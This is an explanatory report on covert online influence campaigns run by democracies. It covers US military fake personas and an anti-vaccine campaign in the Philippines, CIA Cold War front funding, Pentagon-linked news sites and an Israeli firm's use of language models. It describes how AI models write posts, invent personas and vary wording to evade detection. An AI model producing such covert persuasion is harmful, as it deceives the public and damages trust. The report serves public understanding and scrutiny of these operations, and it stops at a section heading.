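# Covert online influence campaigns by democracies: what exposure costs, and what rules should govern AI persuasion by states

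## What covert influence campaigns are and how democracies came to run them

A covert influence campaign is an organised effort by a state to change what people think or do while hiding its role. The best-known ones are Russian, Chinese and Iranian, but several democracies have run them too. In July 2020 a Twitter (now X) account posing as a Filipino user posted a message in Tagalog beside a picture of a syringe and a Chinese flag. It said that Covid and the vaccine both came from China and that nobody should trust China. A Reuters investigation, published in TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), found at least 300 such accounts and traced the campaign to the US military. A senior defence official acknowledged it. The Philippines was a US ally short of vaccines, and its people had no way of knowing that the messages came from a foreign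 military. The case raises the questions of whether an elected government should ever do this and what harm it suffers when people find out.

### Who is speaking

Persuasion by a state is overt, or attributed, when the state openly identifies itself as the source. US Special Operations Command started a set of foreign-language news sites around 2008, and according to Lawfare, the early ones openly acknowledged their military sponsor. Attribution is weak when the sponsor is named only in vague terms or where few readers look. The Intercept (2026) found that two current sites, the Arabic Al-Fassel and the Persian Pishtaz News, carried the disclosure on their "About" pages, while the Pishtaz News Instagram account had none. Covert messaging names no sponsor, or a false one.

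Older writing on propaganda uses the same scale. The Media Manipulation Casebook, a research glossary, calls propaganda white when its source is clear, grey when the source is unclear and black when the source is disguised, often as the group the propaganda is meant to discredit. States hide the source on the theory that readers discount a foreign government's words but will accept the same ideas from an outlet that looks neutral (*Types of propaganda*, American Foreign Relations). That theory is not obviously right. Wood (2021) found in *Propaganda, obviously* that the American grocery chain A&P was fairly open about paying for its 1930s campaign against a tax on chain stores, and that the campaign won anyway.

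Psychological operations are a military category, and the official definition does not mention concealment. The Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) defines them as "planned operations that convey selected information and indicators to foreign audiences" in order to influence emotions, reasoning and ultimately behaviour in the department's favour. This covers both a fake account and a leaflet signed by an army and dropped over enemy lines. From 2010 until this memo, the Pentagon called them Military Information Support Operations, or MISO, a name that still appears in older statutes.

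A fake persona is an invented person, with a name, a picture and a history, in whose name somebody runs an online account. Brian B., Fleshman and colleagues (2020) call it a "false presence". When many such accounts work together, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls the result coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, false identities must be central to the operation, and its operators must use adversarial methods to avoid detection or to look authentic. If the operators are in a different country from their audience, Meta also calls it foreign interference. The policy applies even if everything the accounts post is true, because the violation, as CSET's *Old Meets New in Online Influence* puts it, lies in the deceptive use of fake accounts. An earlier version of the policy had a separate heading for operations attributable to a government,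 but the current one does not.

### Harm from the message, harm from the discovery

Direct harm is the damage a campaign's messages do whether or not anyone identifies the sponsor. A Filipino who believed the July 2020 post, refused the Chinese Sinovac vaccine and fell ill would have been harmed even if the Pentagon's role had never become known. Nobody knows how many people this happened to. Reuters could not determine how widely the posts travelled or whether they led to deaths, and many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016.

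Blowback is damage to the sponsor or to third parties that follows from exposure. Exposure is the moment when the sponsor becomes publicly known or someone credibly alleges who it is. A clear example of harm to third parties comes from spying. The CIA set up a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad as cover for its hunt for Osama bin Laden. When Pakistanis learned of the ruse, some turned against an unrelated polio vaccination campaign and attacked its health workers. According to TimesLIVE, this contributed to the return of polio.

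The Scientific American headline *The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* describes both direct harm from a covert message and blowback from its exposure. These harms call for different remedies. Better concealment makes blowback less likely but doesn't reduce direct harm, and may increase it, because a message is less likely to be corrected if nobody suspects its origin. A campaign with harmless content can still do great damage if its sponsor is exposed.

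"Blowback" also has a broader popular meaning. The word goes back to an internal 1954 CIA report on the coup in Iran, which The Intercept quotes, and Chalmers Johnson's *Blowback* extended it to the unintended results of American actions abroad in general. The narrower meaning, damage that happens only through exposure, is the useful one for judging secret persuasion.

In this report, "democracies" means states whose governments have to win competitive national elections, including the United States, Britain, France, Israel, India and South Korea. Parts of that list are disputed. Some scholars who grade political systems no longer count India as a democracy, and critics of Israel point to the Palestinians who live under its military rule without a vote in its elections. Responsibility for campaigns is often disputed too. Some governments have admitted their campaigns, others deny them, and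 in some cases the evidence is a technical inference about who controlled a set of accounts.

### Secret money and the disclosures of 1967

Between 1941 and 1943, Britain ran a covert radio station aimed at Germany, as Brian B. and colleagues describe. Its speaker, Der Chef, posed as a loyal Nazi disgusted by lazy and corrupt party officials, but he was a German refugee in England. The station mixed its attacks with dance music and sports scores. Although it hid who was behind it, it used real local facts wherever it could, because facts are hard to dispute.

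During the Cold War, the United States ran its covert influence campaigns through institutions. Communist governments were secretly organising and financing international groups of students, scientists, veterans and women, and the CIA began funding rival groups. Most of what the public knows about this comes from the Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Its best-known case is the National Student Association. Its leaders wanted to compete with Soviet-backed student groups, but the State Department refused them money and Congress rebuffed them. In 1952 the State Department sent them to the CIA. Until 1967, only the association's president and its vice-president for international affairs were supposed to know who was paying. The CIA secretly briefed the new officers after their election each year and obtained a secrecy agreement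 from them.

The money travelled through foundations, some genuine and some that existed only on paper. The committee counted 700 grants of more than $10,000 made between 1963 and 1966 by foundations other than the three largest (Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie). It found CIA money in at least 108 of them, including nearly half of those for international work. By the end of 1967 the agency had also produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books, among them Machiavelli's *The Prince* in Swahili and T. S. Eliot in Russian. Many of the writers did not know the CIA was involved. The CIA also created Radio Free Europe in 1949 to broadcast to Eastern Europe. That station and its sister, Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet Union, claimed to be funded by voluntary contributions.

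Much of this was deceptive only about who was paying. The committee judged that the students mostly put forward their own ideas in their own way. But the CIA also sponsored more than 250 students to attend youth festivals abroad and used them to report on foreign personalities and Soviet security practices, and in 1957 it recruited one with instructions to buy a piece of Soviet equipment in Moscow. The committee concluded that supporting friends turns into controlling them.

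As early as April 1961, a White House memorandum warned that the subsidised groups were losing their value as their cover weakened, according to a declassified history at the National Archives. In 1964 Congressman Wright Patman named eight of the CIA's funding channels at a public hearing. The chief of an evaluation group in the CIA's covert action staff took this as a reason to use foundation cover "more professionally and extensively". One of the student leaders later talked to the magazine *Ramparts*, and the State Department confirmed the story on 14 February 1967.

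President Lyndon Johnson appointed Nicholas Katzenbach, the second-ranking official at the State Department, to lead a committee with CIA director Richard Helms and health secretary John Gardner. Its report, finished in 43 days, recommended that no federal agency give "any covert financial assistance or support, direct or indirect" to the nation's educational or private voluntary organisations. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Cater) to President Johnson* forwarded the report for release, and Johnson adopted the policy on 29 March.

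The committee was worried about blowback, though its report did not use the word. Only a small fraction of American groups working abroad had taken secret money, but the disclosures threw suspicion on all of them, and the committee wanted foreigners to be sure that private American groups really were private. It also urged the government to create an open way of funding such work, with the British Council as one model. A footnote let ministers approve exceptions case by case where overriding national security required it and no open money was available, but never for an educational, philanthropic or cultural organisation.

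Helms signed the report, then wrote to Johnson to object. In *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*, he warned that a public ban put Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty at risk and would slow the government's response to sudden crises abroad. He wanted the report to say simply that the CIA was withdrawing from such groups as fast as national security permitted. Two of Johnson's aides replied that his amendments would cripple the report.

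The rule was narrower than it sounds. Within weeks the CIA told its officers that they could still deal secretly with American companies and fund international organisations based abroad. They could also still work with individual academics and journalists. Before the deadline of 31 December 1967, the agency gave some groups large advances, which it called "surge funding". These kept a few of them going for up to two years. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no violation of the rule, but it judged that many of the restrictions served mainly to prevent further disclosures. It also noted that the policy had never become an executive order or a statute.

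After 1967 the CIA stopped publishing books and magazines inside the United States, yet the official who gave that order also wrote that "fallout" at home from the foreign publications the CIA supported was "inevitable and consequently permissible". A former senior CIA official testified that no one could guarantee that an American news agency would not pick up a story planted in a foreign paper, a risk that existed even when news travelled by telex.

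Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, by contrast, moved to open funding. Senator Clifford Case challenged their hidden funding in January 1971, and the U.S. Senate's *Public Financing of Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty* hearing covered a bill to grant them $30 million publicly and bar them from receiving any other government money. A CIA chronology (1972) dates the end of the agency's funding to 30 June 1971 and the end of all its involvement to 30 March 1972. A 1973 act put the stations under the supervision of a separate public board (Museum of Broadcast Communications, *Board for International Broadcasting*). Both were still on the air two decades later, when the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported a dispute over their budget. Helms had doubted that anyone could find other money that would keep them independent in tone, and he was too pessimistic at least about their survival. This is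 a single, favourable case, since the stations had been building an audience for some twenty years before their sponsor became public.

### From front news sites to AI

For most of the twentieth century, the American military's psychological operations supported combat, typically with leaflets urging enemy soldiers to surrender. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon took on work that the CIA had previously done. Former officials told Reuters that the Pentagon set up front news outlets, paid prominent local figures and sometimes funded television soap operas to turn people against militant groups. The aim had grown from gaining an advantage on one battlefield to shifting opinion across whole regions. By 2010, the military was using fake social media accounts to spread the words of sympathetic local voices, many of whom it was secretly paying, and contractors were building news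 websites to spread the same messages.

All of this needed people who could write like locals and keep a persona going day after day. AI-enabled persuasion, the use of AI models to write, personalise, voice or illustrate messages meant to change minds, or to hold conversations for that purpose, removes much of that labour. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected that cheaper text would attract more propagandists, that writers with no feel for the target's language would sound more credible, and that chatbots would let propagandists try to persuade people one at a time. They also expected campaigns to become harder to detect, because investigators often catch a network when its accounts paste the same text, and a model can word every post differently. Image and video generators now supply faces for personas and footage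 of events that never happened. AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves, can open accounts, post, read replies and answer them. Researchers have since run many experiments on whether such messages change more minds.

### Only the failures are on record

Outsiders can study only the campaigns that were discovered, and these are not a random sample. The Pentagon's review of the Covid campaign concluded that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had taken inadequate steps to hide the accounts' origin. Any similar campaign run with more care has left no public trace. Discovered campaigns do not always become public either. Facebook's staff spotted the military's accounts in the summer of 2020 and complained to the Pentagon, which asked the company to leave many of them up. The public learned of the anti-vaccine posts in June 2024. Meta says its public reports do not cover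 every network it acts against. Even the Senate Intelligence Committee, with sworn testimony and access to classified files, wrote that it had "far from the full picture", because the CIA had selected and screened the files on its relations with the media and withheld the titles of some of its propaganda books.

Exposed campaigns can show what follows exposure, but not how likely exposure is, because nobody outside government knows how many campaigns there were. They may also make covert persuasion look less effective than it is if poorly hidden campaigns also tend to be less persuasive, but no one has shown that they do. Defenders of secret campaigns can always reply that the good ones are still secret, and only an overseer with access to the files could check that claim.

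## The American military's campaigns and what followed their exposure

Outsiders know more about the American military's online campaigns than about those of any other democracy. Twitter and Meta gave researchers data on some of the accounts, former officials talked to reporters, and the main contractor's name appeared in Google's public register of advertisers. The record starts in 2008 with a publicly known programme.

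### Websites that named their sponsor

Special Operations Command launched a group of news sites around 2008 under the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, for readers in the Middle East, Central Asia and South Asia. General Dynamics Information Technology, a defence contractor, held the original contract. Sites such as Al-Shorfa, Mawtani and Central Asia Online named their sponsor, so nobody had to expose the initiative, and people argued instead about whether its journalism was honest and whether it achieved anything.

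Joshua Kucera, a journalist at Eurasianet, drew on a 2011 investigation by David Trilling, who found that the US military's site Central Asia Online played down the Uzbek government's abuses and uncritically repeated its claims about terrorism. In September 2011 the State Department named Uzbekistan a country "of particular concern" for religious freedom. A day earlier, the site had defended the government's crackdown in a story headed "Uzbekistan fights terror, not religion, analysts say", which relied on members of state-approved religious groups. A reader who noticed the military's name on the site could still have been misinformed.

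In November 2013 a Senate measure proposed closing the sites, and the White House objected. Roll Call's *White House Wants to Keep Pentagon Propaganda Websites* (2013) reports that the White House called the initiative the Pentagon's "only synchronized online influence effort" able to challenge extremist propaganda on the web. Despite the objection, Congress limited the initiative's funds in Section 344 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2014* (2013). Kucera quotes the rule, which barred the Defense Department from spending any of that year's authorised money on the initiative, except $2 million to end the programme and move some of its capabilities to other parts of the military.

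The sites came back under new names, as DiResta showed in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026). Al-Shorfa became Al-Mashareq, Mawtani became Diyaruna, and Central Asia Online split into Caravanserai, Salaam Times and Pakistan Forward. The new sites still named their sponsor, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. But they usually named it on an "About" page, and most readers saw the articles through social media posts that did not mention the sponsor. One contractor who had run the old sites lost the job and went to work for Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

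There is good evidence linking the new sites to the old ones. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, matched them with high confidence by comparing domain registrations, shared technical infrastructure and social media activity. It also treated the old sites as part of the initiative until 2016, two years after Congress voted to end it. This does not show that anyone broke the law, because Congress had cut off one named programme, and its exception for moving capabilities elsewhere may have covered the successors. But it does show that banning a named programme can achieve little when the military is free to continue the same work under another name.

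### The accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022

By 2020, fake personas were recommending some of these sites. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed overlapping groups of accounts for breaking their rules. They shared part of the data with Graphika, a company that maps online networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research centre that studied abuse of social media. Twitter's data covered 146 accounts and almost 300,000 tweets, and Meta's covered 83 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and groups. The researchers set aside the Twitter accounts that belonged to the open web initiative. The rest had run a series of covert campaigns over nearly five years, with further accounts on YouTube, Telegram and three other platforms.

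| Audience | Twitter accounts | Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and groups | Main language | Main stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | 12 | 35 | Russian | American aid; Russia as a threat; China's treatment of Uighurs |
| Iran | 21 | 13 | Persian | Corruption, repression and the cost of Iran's wars abroad |
| Afghanistan | 6 | 2 | Pashto | Crimes of Iran, the Taliban and Islamic State |
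| Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Yemen | 30 | 21 | Arabic | Iranian-backed militias; Houthi landmines; Russia and food shortages |

Many of the accounts posed as news outlets. Dariche News told its Iranian readers that it was independent and "unaffiliated with any group or organization", but it took much of its material from the Persian services of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the US government funds openly. Intergazeta, an outlet aimed at Central Asia, copied articles from the BBC's Russian service and the independent Russian site Meduza, changed a few words and sometimes dropped the credit. Other accounts posed as ordinary people, often Iranian women, and mixed poetry, food and cats in with their political posts. Several used software-generated faces, which researchers could spot because the program always put the eyes in the same place.

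Much of what the accounts posted was true, or at least came from reputable sources. They shared Amnesty International's work on executed prisoners and counts of Yemenis killed by Houthi mines. Other posts spread rumours. In March 2022 a fake account aimed at Afghans, including people with relatives in Iran, tweeted that the bodies of refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. It linked to a video on a site that Central Command sponsored, which relied on unverified claims from an Afghan official and a nurse.

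The covert campaign may also have reached an openly funded American broadcaster. The covert accounts promoted at least four petitions, including two that asked the Kazakh government to ban Russian television channels, and were often the first to share the links on Facebook. Four articles on Radio Liberty's Kazakh site then carried one of the petitions. The researchers could not tell whether the operation had written it. If it had, Radio Liberty, which Congress moved to open funding in the 1970s, was reporting a covert American campaign as local opinion.

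The researchers could not explain the purpose of four accounts aimed at Iran. These accounts sided with the country's hardliners, praised the dead general Qasem Soleimani and called moderate politicians traitors. They never attacked the United States, though real hardliners would have done so constantly.

The best evidence of American involvement came from an Arabic-language Twitter account called Discoverer. Archived copies from before May 2021 gave its location as Florida and described it as "belonging to the U.S. Central Command". The operators later removed that description and gave the account a computer-generated face. A matching Facebook page used the same face and posed as an Iraqi man. Other accounts shared links to Central Command's sites or posted word-for-word translations of US embassy press releases, and Dariche News ran at least 50 articles that mentioned the command. The timing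 of the posts is weaker evidence, because activity peaked between noon and 6 p.m. Greenwich time, which is the working morning and early afternoon in Florida but also the afternoon and evening in the target countries.

The researchers did not name a sponsor and called the origin of the covert campaigns unclear. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as "presumptive countries of origin", Meta listed only the United States, and neither company named an organisation or shared its technical evidence. That evidence came out later, in an internal X document that Reuters reviewed for its story on the vaccine campaign. X had used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to Tampa, Florida, where Central Command and its contractors were operating them.

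The campaigns had run for almost five years before two companies and two research groups described them. A month later, the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, had ordered the military commands to review their online influence work. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2022 study, says the worry went beyond false claims, because fake personas could damage American credibility even when what they said was true. Few people had seen the posts, so the review must have come from officials' worry about blowback rather than from the posts' effect on readers.

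### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

Some of the accounts in the 2022 study had also been used in a campaign against Chinese vaccines, but the public did not learn of it until almost two years later. In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan or that it had come from a US Army laboratory. According to a US Justice Department complaint, Chinese intelligence operatives spread the laboratory story through fake accounts. One former Pentagon leader told Reuters that the pandemic was the "bolt of energy" that set off a long-delayed American counteroffensive.

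The Pentagon was worried about Chinese aid as well as Chinese propaganda. China was sending masks and promising vaccines to poorer countries, while the United States was vaccinating Americans first. In July 2020 the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, said he had asked Xi Jinping to put his country near the front of the queue for vaccines, and in the same speech said the Philippines would stop challenging Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. China granted the request within days. A US officer directly involved in the campaign conceded that America had done badly at sharing vaccines: "So what was left to us was to throw shade on China's."

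General Jonathan Braga, who commanded American special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed for a response and gave the work to psychological operations soldiers and contractors in Tampa. At least six senior State Department officials objected, arguing in video calls with the Pentagon that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. One former diplomat said that relations with Manila were already "hanging from a thread". In earlier years their opposition might have stopped the plan, but a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed in 2019 allowed commanders to bypass them.

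Work on the campaign began in the spring of 2020. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, nearly all created that summer, and most of their posts centered on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The posts disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Sinovac's vaccine reached the Philippines in March 2021 and was the main one available there for about a year. During that time, Filipinos who avoided it because of the posts had few alternatives.

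Central Command ran its own version of the campaign in Central Asia and the Middle East, playing on religious doubts about vaccines. Vaccines sometimes contain pork gelatin, and some Muslims feared that Chinese ones might be haram (forbidden). One military account posted in April 2021 that China could not be trusted because it was hiding the gelatin in its vaccine. Sinovac has said that its vaccine contained nothing from pigs, and many Islamic authorities held that a life-saving injection would be permissible even if it did. One image showed a pig made of syringes, and another showed a Chinese flag as a curtain, with women in hijabs on one side and pigs stuck with needles on the other. The target region included Uzbekistan, which had taken part in trials of a Chinese vaccine and gave out tens of millions of doses.

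In the summer of 2020, Facebook urged the military to stop using the accounts because they were fake and were spreading misinformation about Covid. The Pentagon answered that many of them were used for counterterrorism and promised to end the Covid messages, but it did not. After Joe Biden took office in January 2021, Facebook executives complained to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. A senior official there recalled being shocked, because the new administration wanted people everywhere to get vaccinated. By spring the council had ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messaging.

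Even after that order, Reuters found, anti-vaccine posts continued through April and other deceptive Covid messages lasted into the summer. Reuters could not establish why. One possible explanation is that military leaders had too little control over their contractors, as the Pentagon's own review found. The Pentagon began that review in late 2021, after Facebook complained, and expanded it in 2022, after the Stanford researchers flagged some of the same accounts. The review also found other social and political messaging that a senior defence official, who would not say what it was, called "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military aim.

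Reuters published its findings in June 2024, four years after the campaign began and three years after it ended. A senior Pentagon official acknowledged the campaign but gave no details, and a spokeswoman pointed to China's own disinformation about the origins of Covid. Before the Reuters report, the Pentagon had privately restored a role for diplomats in approving such operations. It had also kept General Dynamics IT, the contractor whose poor concealment the review had criticised, awarding it a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue providing clandestine influence services.

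Filipinos reacted angrily. "Why did you do it when people were dying?" asked Nina Castillo-Carandang, a former adviser to the government and the World Health Organization. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, said she had known nothing about the campaign. The health department said the findings deserved investigation, and the Philippine Senate held a hearing. The Pentagon then admitted "missteps" in its Covid messaging in a letter to the Philippine government, and said its oversight had since improved. "Missteps" is a mild word for a campaign that six senior diplomats had opposed beforehand and that continued after a promise to stop. But with the letter, the United States did at least officially tell an ally's government what it had done to that country's citizens.

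The CIA's campaign on Chinese social media stayed secret for a similar length of time. Donald Trump authorised it in 2019, and Reuters revealed it in March 2024. A small group of operatives used false identities to spread damaging stories about Xi's government, hoping to turn Chinese opinion against it. The CIA declined to comment. None of the accounts or posts are public, so outsiders can't compare what the operatives wrote with the military's messages.

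### Seven sites and an advertising budget

In April 2026, Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported on Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, the two sites that carried their disclosures on "About" pages. Both had been running since 2023. Their notices no longer mentioned Central Command. They described the publisher as an international media organisation "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". DiResta, now at Georgetown University, examined the code behind the two sites and found five other sites with the same numbering in their web addresses. The numbers run from one to nine, with two and five missing, so there may be more sites.

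The seven sites cover much of the world. Al-Fassel publishes in Arabic about Iran and its allies, and Pishtaz News publishes in Persian about Iran. Kontur Novosti publishes anti-Kremlin news in Russian, BlueShift News covers space, and Focus News is for readers in the Indo-Pacific. GlobalWatch covers defence in languages including Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean. Entorno Diario published mainly in Spanish and English until it went offline after a little more than two years. DiResta believes it was the first Pentagon-linked site of its type aimed at Latin America.

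DiResta found no fake personas promoting the sites, which apparently paid for promotion instead. On X, accounts with tiny followings would get hundreds of thousands of views for some posts and almost none for others, a pattern that fits paid promotion. Together, the accounts drew more than 67 million views. Google and Meta publish records of advertisements, but X has no full public archive, so her conclusion about X is an inference. Al-Fassel's advertisements on Meta's platforms targeted Lebanon, Yemen and Egypt. Kontur Novosti's targeted four Ukrainian regions, including Kyiv and Kharkiv. Like the Philippines in 2020, Ukraine was friendly to the United States. Meta flagged several of the advertisements for lacking a required disclaimer.

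DiResta studied the site Entorno Diario most closely. She recovered 553 of its articles, published between July 2023 and September 2025, from an internet archive. Roughly a third were ordinary copy from the news agency Agence France-Presse. About 70 per cent of the 553 mentioned China or a Chinese organisation, and none seemed to show China's presence in Latin America in a good light. She then checked 42 articles the site had promoted on X by reading them and running them through two AI language models. The events they described had happened, nearly all the sources were real, and the only major factual error was confusing a Colombian gang with a Mexican cartel.

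The site slanted its coverage through its choice of stories and the way it combined facts. One article reported that an ambulance had to take a woman stabbed in Bogotá to a distant hospital, and that a Chinese company was more than two years late in building a nearer one. Both facts were true, but combining them invited readers to blame China for her death. The headline of another article linked dissident Colombian guerrillas to China because police had seized illegally mined ore that might eventually have reached a Chinese buyer. A fact-checker going through such an article sentence by sentence would find little wrong with it.

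DiResta also counted 55 names in the bylines across the seven sites and could not verify 31 of them. One was the Chinese name of Garfield, the cartoon cat, and another, Aurora Lane, is the name of a journalist in the film *Passengers*. DiResta acknowledges that some may be pseudonyms that protect local writers, a reasonable precaution for anyone reporting on armed groups or the Iranian state.

Readers learned very little from the funding notices. Users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check Entorno Diario's claims about 31 times, and in the replies DiResta read it never mentioned American funding. One person asked Grok three times whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist". Others blamed an Entorno Diario post on bot farms that supported a government. Across the whole network, she found only one user who correctly identified the US government as the source. Readers could tell that somebody was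 paying, but the weak label left them to guess who, and they sometimes suspected a country that had nothing to do with it.

General Dynamics IT appears in Google's records as the verified advertiser for all seven sites and for Central Command's openly labelled magazine. Four of the sites also share tracking code with Al-Mashareq, which names Central Command as its sponsor. This evidence ties the network to the military's usual contractor and to the military's earlier sites, but it does not prove who commissioned or edited the articles or which officer approved them, and DiResta leaves those questions open. She also treats it as only a possibility that the 2022 review caused the switch from fake accounts to advertising.

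Nearly three years passed between the launch of the first sites and The Intercept's story. Entorno Diario's archive ends in September 2025, months before the story, so exposure probably did not close it. The others carried on, and in May 2026, a month after the story, Pishtaz News, BlueShift and GlobalWatch were still running advertisements on Meta's platforms.

### Influencers with undisclosed jobs at the Pentagon

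All these campaigns targeted foreigners. US law forbids the military from aiming propaganda at Americans, and Reuters found no sign that the vaccine campaign had done so. In August 2026, a different kind of concealment came to light within the US when The Washington Post's *Pentagon secretly installs military influencers in civilian roles* (2026) identified three retired colonels with large followings on X who had held undisclosed Pentagon jobs while defending Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth online.

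They were Rob Maness, who has more than 135,000 followers; Kurt Schlichter, who has nearly 620,000; and Thomas Anderson, who writes as Cynical Publius and has more than 323,000. Pentagon records showed that each had an official email address, of the kind given to civilian employees, in the office of the undersecretary who runs personnel policy. In July Maness published a letter in the Post backing Hegseth's plan to send fewer officers to elite universities. He signed it as a retired Air Force officer, and the newspaper says he did not disclose any tie to the Pentagon. In August Schlichter told his followers that they were lucky to have Hegseth.

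The Post reported no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon told the three what to write or paid them for their posts. Anderson replied that he had been a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days a year, only until 26 July. He said that he had worked solely on a task force reviewing the war colleges, which train senior officers, and that no government source had ever paid him for anything he wrote. If so, this was an undisclosed conflict of interest rather than a covert influence campaign. His defence still doesn't answer the whole complaint, because a reader who takes him for an outside observer will give his praise of Hegseth more weight than the same words from one of Hegseth's staff, even if nobody paid for it. The student leaders of the 1950s and 1960s were in a similar position, since they mostly held their own opinions and their audiences did not know about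 the CIA's involvement.

The exact start dates of the appointments are not public. Anderson says the task force recruited him after an article he published in February 2026, and two people told the Post that all three men visited the Army War College for the task force in May. That would mean the appointments were exposed within months, partly because other influencers had already drawn attention. Earlier in August, the department had confirmed that Jennica Pounds, who posts as DataRepublican, was on its staff. The UnPopulist, quoting the Pentagon's statement, reports that she started in July, a month after the expiry of the Pentagon press credential she had held while covering the department as a journalist.

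The Pentagon declined to say what roles Maness, Schlichter and Anderson held, whether they drew salaries or how long the jobs would last. Before he replied himself, Anderson had argued on X that people with his kind of appointment are in many cases "prohibited from revealing their status because of the sensitive nature of their work." A review of military colleges is not an obvious example of such work, though his claim may be true of some appointments. In May the department had announced that Jerry Dunleavy, a journalist at the conservative outlet Just the News, was helping with its review of the fall of Afghanistan.

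## Campaigns exposed in Israel, France, India and South Korea

The covert American accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022 used AI for little more than generating faces. By the spring of 2024, an Israeli firm was using language models to write posts and invent fictitious authors for them, and later Israeli cases added fabricated video and then AI agents. The French, Indian and South Korean cases involved older methods, with soldiers or intelligence officers allegedly behind the accounts. The South Korean case matters because the country's courts sent the man in charge to prison.

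### An Israeli firm and the US Congress

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts at Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), OpenAI's report on the case, says the firm's staff used its models to write web articles and social media comments, and to invent personas of a chosen age, gender and location. They also tried to research Israelis who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, the country's trade union federation, but the models would not supply personal information. The articles appeared on four websites that posed as activist groups, and the comments appeared on X, Facebook and Instagram. Some accounts attacked UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees. Others warned Canadians about radical Islamists, or told Americans that Qatar's investments threatened their way of life.

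The work was careless despite the new technology. One comment about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. Several accounts used the same generated face, and sometimes two of them replied to the same post. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, accounts with the profiles of Black men described themselves as a "middle-aged Jewish woman".

Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and a group that belonged to the same operation. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) describes accounts posing as Jewish students, African Americans and worried local citizens, which commented under the posts of news organisations and US lawmakers. Real users often replied that the comments were propaganda. Meta's automated systems had been disabling many of the accounts before the company began to investigate,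 and the operators kept adding replacements, probably bought from account farms. Meta began its investigation after DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, published findings on suspicious accounts on X. Meta banned Stoic and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

Neither company said who was paying. On 5 June 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had hired Stoic for about $2 million, citing documents and four Israeli officials, according to Ynetnews' *Israel runs covert influence campaign targeting US lawmakers, report*. The campaign began in October 2023, the month of the Hamas attack on Israel. It concentrated on Black Democrats in Congress, including Senator Raphael Warnock, Representative Ritchie Torres and Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House of Representatives. The accounts urged them to keep funding Israel's military.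 Torres was already one of Israel's firmest supporters in his party. Nordot reported that he denounced the campaign.

FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks misinformation, published its own evidence the same day. *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (Huo, 2024) explains how the group tied five websites to Stoic. The sites shared an internet address, and their publicly available source code contained Stoic's domain name and pointed to a user whose name resembled that of a Stoic co-founder. One site labelled American universities "safe" or "unsafe" for Jewish students. Another focused on the historic slave trade in East Africa, in which some of the slavers were Muslims. Miriyam Aouragh, an anthropologist at the University of Westminster, thought the purpose was to split Black Americans from Palestinians.

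OpenAI, Meta and FakeReporter linked the accounts to Stoic from different data, so that link is solid. Stoic's link to the ministry depends on the Times's documents and sources, and the ministry denies it. The minister, Amichai Chikli, called the story "absolute lies whose purpose is harming Israel". Stoll, who quotes him in *'Absolute Lies': Israeli Minister Denounces New York Times Article*, also considered the accusation false. Stoic probably had other customers too. Its accounts praised the Histadrut in Hebrew, and in May 2024 they began attacking India's ruling party during a national election, though OpenAI disrupted that work within a day. It would be odd for a ministry responsible for relations with Jews abroad to pay for either. So even if the Times is right, outsiders can't tell how much of Stoic's posting was for the ministry.

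Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador in Washington, called for an Israeli investigation and said the campaign did strategic damage to a country at war. Achiya Schatz, who runs FakeReporter, said the group's earlier findings on Israeli campaigns had made little impact in Israel, where many people thought it reasonable to retaliate on social media. The practice dates back to at least 2009, when an official at Israel's foreign ministry told a newspaper that the ministry was hiring people to write supportive messages in foreign languages, and that they did not have to say whom they worked for.

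A unit of Canada's foreign ministry that monitors foreign interference corroborated "elements" of the reports but could not decisively attribute the network to any state. Global News' *Canada confirms 'elements' of alleged Israeli misinformation campaign targeting politicians* (2024) reports that the ministry still took its concerns directly to the Israeli government. This was a more formal response than one might expect towards a friendly state. No prosecution or official Israeli inquiry is publicly known.

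### PRISONBREAK and the bombing of Evin Prison

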